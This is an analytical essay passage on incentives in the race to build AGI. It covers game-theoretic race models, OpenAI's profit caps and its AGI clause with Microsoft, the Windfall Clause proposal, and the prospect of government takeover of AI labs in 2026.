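In these models firms race despite a danger that threatens all of them. Other models suggest that the same danger can make them stop.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if (0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c. Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, x is 0.25 and c is 15. Accelerating against a cautious rival then gains 0.25 × 80 = 20, which is more than the loss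 of 15, so both countries accelerate. If second place is worth 60 and first place is still worth 100, the gain is only 10, so neither country wants to accelerate first. Even then, each would accelerate if it expected the other to, which is why the report strongly emphasizes ways to verify what a rival is doing.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits continuously instead of competing for a single prize. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the firms risk disaster only when the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. In one example, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and a firm's profit rises by 2 for each unit of its own capability and falls by 1 for each unit of its rival's. If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a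 joint slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, they may settle into either racing or pacing, where both advance no faster than safety does. Above 1, racing against a rival that never slows down is no longer worthwhile, and pacing is the only outcome left. If capability were twice as profitable, that upper limit would double to 2, so a greater reward for progress allows racing to continue at higher levels of danger. Secrecy also makes pacing harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

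*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion about danger, that the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't delay deployment. It models two players deciding when to deploy AGI in a race already under way, where the one that comes second gets almost nothing. A catastrophe harms both equally whoever deploys first, so the harm cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Making the catastrophe worse only widens the range of situations in which the players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The paper also predicts that "warning shots", accidents short of extinction, would not deter them.

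The disagreement is about whether a firm that slows down expects its rival to slow down too. If it does, it can lower the danger by holding back, and it has more reason to do so when the danger is greater. If it expects the rival to deploy regardless, it faces the danger either way and may as well try to win. The RAND model includes both cases, because once one country has accelerated, the shared harm no longer affects what the other should do.

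*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Hassabis and Amodei expressing the more cooperative view at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Hassabis answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In the paper's model, a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, they compete only up to a definite point. If each strongly suspects that its rival will never stop, both keep going until disaster, so this suspicion can be as dangerous as a belief that the prize is enormous.

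Openness seems to help in these newer models, although it increased the danger in the one by Armstrong and colleagues. Teams in that older model choose a level of safety only once, so they can use information about a rival only to judge how much safety they must sacrifice to compete. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models watch each other and respond, so a firm that slows down can hope its rivals will too. Labs are closer to the newer models because they make many decisions over several years, but a final sprint settled by one decision to release a system would be closer to the older one.

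### An assumed prize, and people who play for one

Most of this work assumes that the prize exists. The models can show what a firm would do if it believed in the prize, but none of them is evidence that the belief is correct. Abraham and colleagues allow for a valuable second place and acknowledge that a follower might even do better than the leader by learning from its efforts, which would reverse the incentive to hurry.

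They also assume that competitors calculate well and agree about the danger. Experiments can at least test how people behave when they face the choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyzed the choices of 341 people who could develop safely or unsafely in each round of a race. The maximum risk to an unsafe player was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. Players often chose unsafe development in all three versions, even though the risk fell on them alone and so counted against them in the comparison with a rival.

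*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives language models the rules of a similar race. The player who makes the most progress wins a prize of 100, and players who tie split it. Only the winner then risks losing everything, while the loser keeps what it earned during the race. Unsafe development earns more in every round, so a player has a reason to choose it even without the prize. The language models followed more extreme strategies than people did. The title refers to some variety among the human players.

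Small games like these cannot reproduce what a chief executive feels about a trillion-dollar market or human extinction. The three versions of the human experiment also varied the risk but not the size of the prize, so they do not show how much more carefully people would have played for a smaller prize. The finding about falling behind is more useful because it does not depend on players working out an equilibrium. If it carries over to companies, a lab that has just lost the lead is the most likely to cut corners.

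## Profit caps, AGI clauses and windfall pledges

A firm has less reason to cut corners in a race if it has less to lose by not winning, so companies could in principle make the race safer by agreeing in advance to share the prize. Between 2018 and 2020, people at OpenAI and elsewhere designed several ways to do this. OpenAI limited what its investors could earn, excluded AGI from its license to Microsoft, and promised to help a careful rival that was about to build AGI first. A group of researchers proposed that AI companies pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes. An ordinary software company would have little use for such arrangements, since they matter only if somebody builds AGI or makes an extraordinary amount of money.

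### OpenAI's capped-profit company

OpenAI (2019) announced in March 2019 that it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff and would raise the money through a new company controlled by its nonprofit. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, whose returns would be capped at $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. According to OpenAI (2024), the first round raised over $100 million, so its investors could collect over $10 billion in all.

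The 100-fold limit applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each later investor and expected the multiples to fall as it made progress. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion that July, was not part of the first round. By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. The post also cites 2023 press reports that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate an eightfold cap would rise to about fiftyfold after ten years, giving patient investors a much looser limit than the original number suggests.

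The effect of a profit cap on racing depends on how much second place is worth. Suppose AGI creates a market worth $10 trillion, which the winner and the runner-up split 70 to 30, and OpenAI could pay all its investors their capped maximum with $1 trillion. Those investors would get the same amount whether OpenAI came first or second, so they would have no financial reason to push it to beat a rival. If the winner took everything, they would get nothing from second place and would still have a strong financial reason to want OpenAI to win. The cap therefore did least to weaken the racing incentive of investors who believed most strongly in a decisive prize.

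The cap also left other motives in place. The nonprofit stood to receive whatever the investors did not, so its directors could want to win in order to spend the money well, and a cap would not make a founder any less afraid of Google. In practice, the arrangement for sharing the prize also funded a faster race. The new company brought in over $1.1 billion within its first year, whereas OpenAI had raised only about $137 million in cash donations as a nonprofit.

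The first cap is weaker evidence than it seems that OpenAI's founders believed in the prize. A founder who privately expected modest success could promise away everything above a 100-fold return without expecting to give anything up, and the promise would advertise how large the returns might be. The single-digit caps are better evidence, because a successful company could reach them without AGI, and its investors would then give up profits.

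### Why OpenAI removed the caps

OpenAI's main defense is that the caps kept out capital it needed. In December 2024 it wrote that its 2019 estimate for building AGI had been about $10 billion. It said large companies were now investing hundreds of billions in AI, and investors at that scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Fortune (2024) noted that some potential investors may already have declined to invest because of the caps and the unusual structure.

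Some arithmetic supports the defense. An investor who thinks OpenAI has a 10 percent chance of returning 60 times the investment, and will otherwise return nothing, would expect to get back an average of $6 per dollar. An eightfold cap cuts that to 80 cents, so the investor should refuse. Another investor, who sees a 50 percent chance of tripling the money and a 50 percent chance of losing it all, would expect an average of $1.50 per dollar with or without the cap. So a low cap mostly drives away investors who are betting on an enormous outcome, and a company that may lose money for several more years before it reaches AGI depends on them.

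OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in 2024 with the caps still in place. But in a court filing, it said recent investors had insisted on terms that released them from some commitments, or let them take their money back with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its structure. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, an October 2025 article from The Verge, reported that OpenAI could lose up to $10 billion if it did not convert by the end of the year. After the conversion, it raised $122 billion in one round. Investors were also investing heavily in Anthropic by then, so not all of that increase came from removing the caps.

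The court filing appears in an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, which Hedley, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) sent to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that April. The signatories included former OpenAI employees and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. They argued that a charity whose purpose is to make AGI benefit everyone has no duty to keep up with its competitors, and could lend its staff and computers to another lab instead. OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars because it intended to stay at the front. Its defense assumes that this serves its mission, which is true only if humanity is better off with OpenAI there than with the lab that would take its place.

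Altman gave a different reason for the change in a May 2025 letter to employees, published by OpenAI (2025). He wrote that the caps had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world of many great AGI companies. This was a clear official retreat from the belief in a single winner, and it matched what he had been telling interviewers. But his reason does not explain why investors cared about the caps. If competition kept every company's profits ordinary, a high cap would almost never take effect and nobody would pay much to remove it. Investors' insistence on removing the caps suggests that they valued the returns the caps would have denied them, although some may only have objected to the unfamiliar paperwork.

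OpenAI designed the caps for a windfall, but ordinary success brought investors' returns close to them without AGI. If OpenAI was worth $3 billion in 2019, its first investors had made a hundredfold gain on paper by April 2025, when Hedley and colleagues put its valuation at $300 billion. Later investors with caps below tenfold could have reached them even sooner.

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the stake of the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, as 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft received roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. The table compares what the nonprofit would get under each arrangement, assuming capped investors and employees had first claim on up to $500 billion, a figure invented for illustration.

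| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part with caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The restructuring left OpenAI's nonprofit better off if OpenAI became a very successful company without winning the race to AGI, but took away most of what the nonprofit would have received if OpenAI won. The nonprofit kept some claim on an extreme outcome through a warrant, which gives it more shares only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Other shareholders' returns are no longer capped, so they have a stronger reason to want OpenAI to finish first rather than second.

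Altman told Congress in May 2023 that "binding legal commitments" capped OpenAI's profits. The commitments did bind investors, who could not have sued for more than the agreed amount. But the parties to a contract can change it if they both agree, and both wanted a change because investors wanted more money and OpenAI wanted more investment. The public, which was supposed to receive the excess profits, was not a party. Its only representatives were the two attorneys general, who negotiated over the restructuring for about a year. They insisted that the nonprofit keep control, a condition recorded in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), but allowed OpenAI to remove the caps.

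### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

OpenAI's 2019 partnership with Microsoft limited Microsoft's rights by level of technology instead of by a sum of money. Microsoft became the preferred partner for selling whatever OpenAI built before AGI. AGI itself was "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", according to an OpenAI statement quoted by VentureBeat. The nonprofit's board, which then had six members, would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. After that, Microsoft could keep selling older models but would have no right to the AGI system, which was expected to make them obsolete.

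That gave the board a formal power that the two companies later narrowed. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion, the maximum total profits it owed its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

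This test measures profit, whereas OpenAI's public definition of AGI concerns what a system can do. If several labs met that definition in the same year and a price war followed, none of them might ever earn $100 billion, and under the contract AGI would not have been achieved. The test also protected Microsoft from the outcome it had most reason to fear, because OpenAI could cut it off only after building something profitable enough to pay it in full.

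The clause gave Microsoft less reason to hurry OpenAI toward AGI, since Microsoft's license stopped there. OpenAI had more reason to reach AGI, or at least to announce that it had, because the company would no longer have to share its best technology. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration and that observers saw the clause as possible leverage for OpenAI. Under the contract OpenAI also paid Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would pay $10 billion a year at that rate, and would be strongly tempted to interpret AGI loosely if declaring it ended the payments.

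The October 2025 agreement, which OpenAI (2025) summarized on the day of the restructuring, removed much of that temptation. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. A verified declaration would still end the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive rights. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would expire after 2030 in any case.

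The same agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The Decoder reported that Microsoft had previously been barred from doing so until 2030. The Verge concluded that "the AGI arms race is on in a way it's never been before". That probably overstates the danger from Microsoft. It owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, so it would collect a good part of the prize if OpenAI won, and in a race model its enmity toward OpenAI would be low. It would lose more if Google won. The agreement also limited the computing power Microsoft could use for any AGI it built with OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared, though the limits were far above what the leading models of the time required.

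The clause lasted another six months. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft would keep its license through 2032, but the license would no longer be exclusive. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead. In September, Brockman suggested that AGI might already be here, but this no longer threatened Microsoft's share of the revenue.

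Nobody tested the AGI clause. A contested declaration of AGI would have sent OpenAI and Microsoft to court over what counts as general intelligence, and each had good reason to settle first. OpenAI had less bargaining power in 2025 because it could not restructure without Microsoft's consent.

If AGI were both near and decisive, the right to exclude Microsoft from it would have been among OpenAI's most valuable assets. OpenAI traded that right for a new corporate structure, access to more capital and the freedom to sell through other cloud companies. This suggests that its leaders did not expect a single moment after which the winner would have everything. They may also have reasoned that OpenAI could not build AGI without the money. Microsoft exchanged a capped claim for an uncapped one. Its new shares were worth about $135 billion, more than the $100 billion that the old contract had reportedly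 promised to it and the other early investors combined.

### The Windfall Clause

A profit cap on one company does not reassure its rivals about the other companies. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed a pledge that every AI company could sign, promising to donate a large part of any profits above a set fraction of world output. They wanted to spread the benefits of AI fairly, and thought firms might agree because a windfall still seemed remote, so signing would give up very little of their expected revenue.

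Such a pledge can work like a tax bracket. Under one made-up schedule, a firm donates nothing from annual profits up to 1 percent of world output, and half of everything above that. If world output is $100 trillion, the threshold is $1 trillion. A firm with $250 billion in profit would donate nothing. A firm with $3 trillion in profit would donate half of the $2 trillion above the threshold, or $1 trillion, and keep the remaining $2 trillion.

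*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds a simpler version of the pledge to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. The winner donates a fixed share of the whole prize. The effect depends on how much the competitors value the causes that receive the money, which the paper calls donation enmity. At 0, a firm considers a donation as good as winning and keeping the money, and at 1, as bad as a disaster. The pledge changes the enmity that matters for the race to

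enmity × (1 − pledge) ÷ (1 − pledge × donation enmity).

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Without a pledge, the leader's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60 percent chance of disaster. If both firms pledge half the prize to causes with a donation enmity of 0.2, effective enmity falls to 0.28. The leader's safety rises to 0.72, and the chance of disaster drops to 28 percent. The donations reduce the prize's value to the leader by a tenth, but the leader is much more likely to receive it. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, and the runner-up's from 0.20 to 0.47. A pledge of 65 percent would be best for the leader, whose payoff would rise to 0.87, because it is just large enough to make full safety possible.

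Firms may also have to decide whether to pledge before anyone knows who is ahead. In the paper's standard case there are two firms, enmity is 0.5, and capabilities vary over a range twice as wide as the capability a firm gives up to be fully safe. Without a pledge, each firm expects a payoff of 0.58. Pledging the entire prize removes the reason to race and guarantees safety, so a firm should agree if its donation enmity is no more than about 0.42. With five firms, the same formulas give a limit of 0.67. A firm in that race would gain by pledging everything even if it would rather see a competitor win than see the money donated, because racing without a pledge is so dangerous.

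The result depends on the pledge taking effect only once every competitor has signed, so one holdout can block it. It also requires that there be a single winner, that a disaster would hurt all the firms equally, and that the signatories expect the winner to pay. A leader that already has enough of an advantage to be fully safe gains nothing from joining after the race has begun. However, the paper finds that most firms would not want to cancel an early pledge after learning who was ahead, though the leader would often like to make it smaller.

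The condition about donation enmity may be the hardest to meet. Investors who care only about their own returns are no better off when a good cause receives the prize than when a disaster destroys it, so their donation enmity is 1. The formula then leaves enmity unchanged. The winner keeps less, but second place is still worth the same fraction of first place, so the firms cut just as many corners. A pledge works on people who would be glad to see the money do good, whoever earned it. Many founders of AI labs say they feel this way, but a smaller share of owners will as the companies sell shares to the public.

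Enforcement is least certain when the prize is largest. O'Keefe and colleagues discussed the possibility that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Courts could probably collect from a firm that had won only a commercial prize, as they regularly do from other rich companies. Under the power version of the belief, however, the pledge depends on the most powerful organization in the world honoring a contract it signed when it was weaker. The Windfall Clause has remained a proposal. OpenAI's capped-profit structure came closest to it in practice, but it bound only OpenAI and ended before any windfall came.

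### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with a careful, value-aligned rival and assist it instead, which goes further than sharing money. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with such a rival even if investors received little or nothing.

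If rivals believed it, this promise could make the race safer than any cap could. A leader can take precautions without fear of losing its lead if it knows the runner-up will help rather than overtake it. But the promise covers only a rival that gets close to AGI *before* OpenAI does, and the leading labs of 2026 were months apart at most. Even if OpenAI's leaders thought Anthropic was careful enough and likely to build AGI within two years, they could still say that OpenAI was just as close. The promise suits a race with one lab far ahead, as DeepMind appeared to be in 2018, but helps little in a close race, where the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

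OpenAI also decides who counts as value-aligned. Hedley and colleagues asked whether the company considered every other frontier lab unfit, and on what grounds. The question is awkward because OpenAI would have to either explain why it alone can be trusted or name a competitor it would help.

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. When Altman published OpenAI's new principles in April 2026, they did not mention stepping aside, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer do so. OpenAI says in them that it expects periods when it will need to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That could mean a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to anything specific. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, with the promise intact.

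Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's 2025 restructuring on the condition that the new company use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission (Delaware News, 2025). The attorney general could object if OpenAI openly renounced the promise in the Charter. Forcing OpenAI to keep the promise would be much harder, because the attorney general would have to prove that a particular rival was careful, value-aligned and closer to AGI than OpenAI was.

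OpenAI's leaders now describe competition more favorably than the Charter does. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress and "helps prevent a concentration of power", much as Brockman had argued in 2016. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Shared standards could protect a careful lab from being undercut without requiring any lab to give up the race. But they would have to bind every serious competitor, a difficulty the Windfall Clause also faces.

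## How the prospect of government takeover changes the race

Profit caps, AGI clauses and windfall pledges all rest on the assumption that whoever builds AGI first will own it. Some people who expect a decisive prize doubt that a government would allow this. A system that lets its owner dominate everyone else would also threaten the state where the owner lives, and that state could use its army to seize the system. A firm that expects to lose the prize soon after winning it has less reason to spend heavily on the race, though it may have more reason to hurry.

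### The argument that a state would step in

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought superintelligence would probably make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months might decide a war. He argued that no government would leave such a weapon with a startup, because the company's chief executive might be able to overthrow the government with it and the company could not stop Chinese spies from copying it. He thought the danger of theft was almost enough by itself to bring the government in.

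Aschenbrenner did not think a government takeover had to mean literal nationalization. The labs might become defense contractors like Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies. Once the danger had passed, they could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used technology from its bombers in the 707 airliner. Even in his forecast, the companies lose control of the most dangerous systems but may keep much of the money, so his argument weakens the hope of ruling the world more than the hope of getting rich.

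The idea has some official support. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". TIME reported that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, began planning in 2022 for AGI's possible arrival.

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to act late. After Einstein's 1939 letter warning of an atomic bomb, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began more than two years later. In March 2020, by contrast, Congress went from near indifference about Covid to spending over a tenth of national output within weeks. Given these precedents, a year without government action does not prove that no takeover is coming, and the forecast is hard to test before 2028.

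*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* challenges the comparison with the atomic bomb by asking which hard step the United States could stop China from reproducing. It rules out the software that developers build around a model to make it more useful, because a few engineers at the author's startup built an effective version in a few months.

A government also won't seize the decisive prize unless it believes there is one. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI until August 2025, told TIME that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion was "overblown and unlikely to happen". A lab that expects an intelligence explosion could therefore expect officials to notice it too late to take over.

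### Control without ownership

*Soft Nationalization*, a response to Aschenbrenner, distinguishes total nationalization, in which the state takes full ownership, from a gradual process in which it gains control through many smaller measures. Total nationalization looks unlikely on this account because Google, Microsoft and Meta are each worth more than $1 trillion and have built their AI labs into the rest of their businesses. American officials also tend to credit private competition for the country's lead, and the government can get most of what it wants more cheaply through the smaller measures.

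The mildest measures on the list are incident reports and inspections. The government could go further and require its approval for large training runs, or place permanent representatives inside a lab. The most extreme measures would be to choose a lab's executives, much as the government took charge of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, or to become the only distributor of the most advanced AI.

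These measures take away different parts of the prize. A ban on foreign customers reduces a company's revenue but leaves it in charge of its technology, so it would discourage a founder who is racing for money. A government veto over how the company uses superintelligence might cost very little revenue, but it would discourage a founder who wants to decide humanity's future.

AI companies would have difficulty leaving the US. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a president could use export controls and emergency economic powers to stop a lab from moving its money, equipment or model weights abroad. Unlike nationalization, neither requires a vote in Congress.

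A government cannot seize everything a lab has. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard points to tacit knowledge, the know-how that employees have never written down. If the government took the chips and the weights, the researchers could still resign. The government therefore has a reason to prefer contracts to seizure, and the firm has some bargaining power over the terms.

### What a takeover does to the value of winning

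For the firm, the value of winning is

chance of keeping the prize × full value + chance of takeover × compensation.

Suppose the full prize is worth 100, the government would pay 10 in compensation, and the chance of a takeover is 60 percent. Winning is then worth

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46,

less than half of what it would be worth if the firm were sure to keep everything.

The effect on racing also depends on what happens to the runner-up. The table assumes that second place is worth 20 if the government stays out. The last column uses the rule from Armstrong and colleagues' race model that the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. The lead here is 0.2, and enmity depends only on how little second place is worth compared with first.

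| What the government may do | Value of winning | Value of second place | Difference | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |
| 60% chance: take only the winner and pay it 10 | 46 | 20 | 26 | 0.35 |
| 60% chance: merge both firms and pay each 10 | 46 | 14 | 32 | 0.29 |
| 60% chance: leave the winner 60 as national contractor and shut out the runner-up | 76 | 8 | 68 | 0.22 |

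In all three takeover cases, firms have less reason to spend money on winning, but they are not always more careful. If the winner becomes the only national contractor, second place loses even more value than first place does, and the leader gives up more safety than it would if the government stayed out.

A founder who fears what Google would do with AGI can worry somewhat less if the government would take it from Google anyway. But that doesn't reassure a founder who also distrusts the government.

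### Reasons to hurry before a takeover

A firm that expects to lose its business on a particular date has little reason to protect profits it would earn after that date. For example, AGI might earn a firm 5 a year, which would be worth 100 today at a discount rate of 5 percent if the profits lasted forever. But the firm expects the government to take over at the end of 2030 and pay nothing. It can reach AGI at the start of 2029, or a year earlier by cutting corners, which would give it three years of profit instead of two. For that extra year, it should accept a risk of up to about one in three that an accident destroys the business. If it expected to keep the profits forever, it should accept a risk of only up to about 5 percent.

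The incentive to rush largely disappears if reaching AGI triggers the takeover, because a firm that gets there sooner also loses its profits sooner. A firm might then wait, or hide what its models can do. Aschenbrenner expects frightening demonstrations of AI's abilities to help persuade officials to act, so his forecast gives labs more reason to be secretive than to hurry. All this is theoretical, since an executive who was rushing to beat a takeover would have good reason not to say so.

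There is better evidence that firms will hurry to become the government's supplier. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. Altman soon admitted that the rush had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026), and said OpenAI was adding terms against domestic surveillance. However, hurrying to sign a contract is not the same as hurrying to build AGI. The supplier's position was also not exclusive for long, so a company that came second could still be a supplier. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

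A lab might also want to lead so that it can influence how the state uses AI, since officials have to listen to a company whose system they cannot replace. But The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reported that a memorandum Trump signed in June 2026 bars vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying an AI system that American forces depend on without prior government approval. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* says the memorandum also requires agencies to end AI programs that contain unauthorized corporate provisions. A lab that wants a say in military uses must now secure it before signing a contract, and may lose the contract by asking.

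State backing could itself speed up the race. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. *Soft Nationalization* predicts that the United States will not slow down without an agreement that includes China. A national victory might not end the race. Gwern argues in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that the first country to reach AGI would show others that it can be done and prompt them to race to catch up. He challenges supporters of a race to explain what the winner would do in the meantime.

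A government that merged its country's AI labs would reduce the number of competitors at home, but whether that makes the race safer depends on how the remaining competitors feel about each other. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, greater enmity between competitors makes disaster more likely. If two governments fear each other more than two companies do, replacing a commercial race with a national one could increase the danger.

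### What company leaders have said about nationalization

Altman has been open to the idea. In March 2026 he said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project" (quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*). He had wondered more than once whether the government would nationalize AI companies, but said he didn't know. During the same dispute over military contracts, he promised that OpenAI would defer to the government, but then called its treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent" and said OpenAI would refuse to carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal (Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift*, 2026).

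Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, is more alarmed. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as having warned other technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". Karp blamed public anger over layoffs, and complained about companies that attribute job cuts to AI when they made them for other reasons. If he is right, the government could take over a firm's ordinary business even if no firm had built a decisive technology. David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way.

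In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Altman also wanted the leading AI companies to give 5 percent of their equity to American sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Whatever his motive, giving up this equity could benefit a firm by making takeover less likely. In the example above, winning is worth 46 to a firm that faces a 60 percent chance of takeover. Giving away 5 percent would pay for itself if it lowered that chance by only three percentage points.

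### What the American government did in 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over terms of use. Before designating the company a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon threatened to force changes to those terms under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for directing private industry. The threat is directly relevant to takeover because the government was claiming the right to command a lab's technology against its owners' wishes, though jhallard notes that it was never clear how the law would have applied. The designation did almost the opposite, pushing Anthropic out of military work. The government told its agencies to stop using Claude, so it is very unlikely that it considered Claude too important to leave in private hands.

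The courts disagreed about the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) describes both rulings. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Neither case was about who owns Anthropic, but the appeals court's reasoning could matter a great deal for soft nationalization, since every lab that updates its own models can influence them.

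The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, coordinates federal AI policy and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its name makes its job sound more dramatic than it is. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new Super Intelligence* (2026). Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. By mid-October it was telling labs to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On December 3 it met OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia to set safety deadlines under the voluntary White House accord (The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock*, 2026).

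So far this is oversight, at the mildest end of the list in *Soft Nationalization*, and the administration has generally been reluctant to go even that far. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the administration presented the accord in September, Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. R&D World reported that in May, Trump canceled the signing of an order with a 90-day review of new models after Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called to say it would slow American labs in their competition with China. The version he signed in June asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days. A lab that saw calls from its competitors' owners stop an order has little reason to expect a takeover soon.

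Trump has directly ruled out nationalizing the labs, but he has not ruled out taking a stake in them. In an interview published on October 1, TIME asked him why the government did not take shares in the labs, and he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The government already owned 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. A similar stake in every AI company would take the same share from winners and losers, so it would shrink the prize slightly without making second place more attractive by comparison.

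A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced in June comes much closer to a takeover. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to citizens and give them votes and seats on the companies' boards. That would halve the owners' financial prize and could end their control.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law. The bill would ban superintelligence rather than transfer it to the state, so if the ban were enforceable, American firms would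 gain nothing by building it first. But a firm that expected the bill to pass might hurry to finish before the law took effect, especially if the firm thought the government would let existing systems keep running.

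## Ways a lead in AI could become permanent

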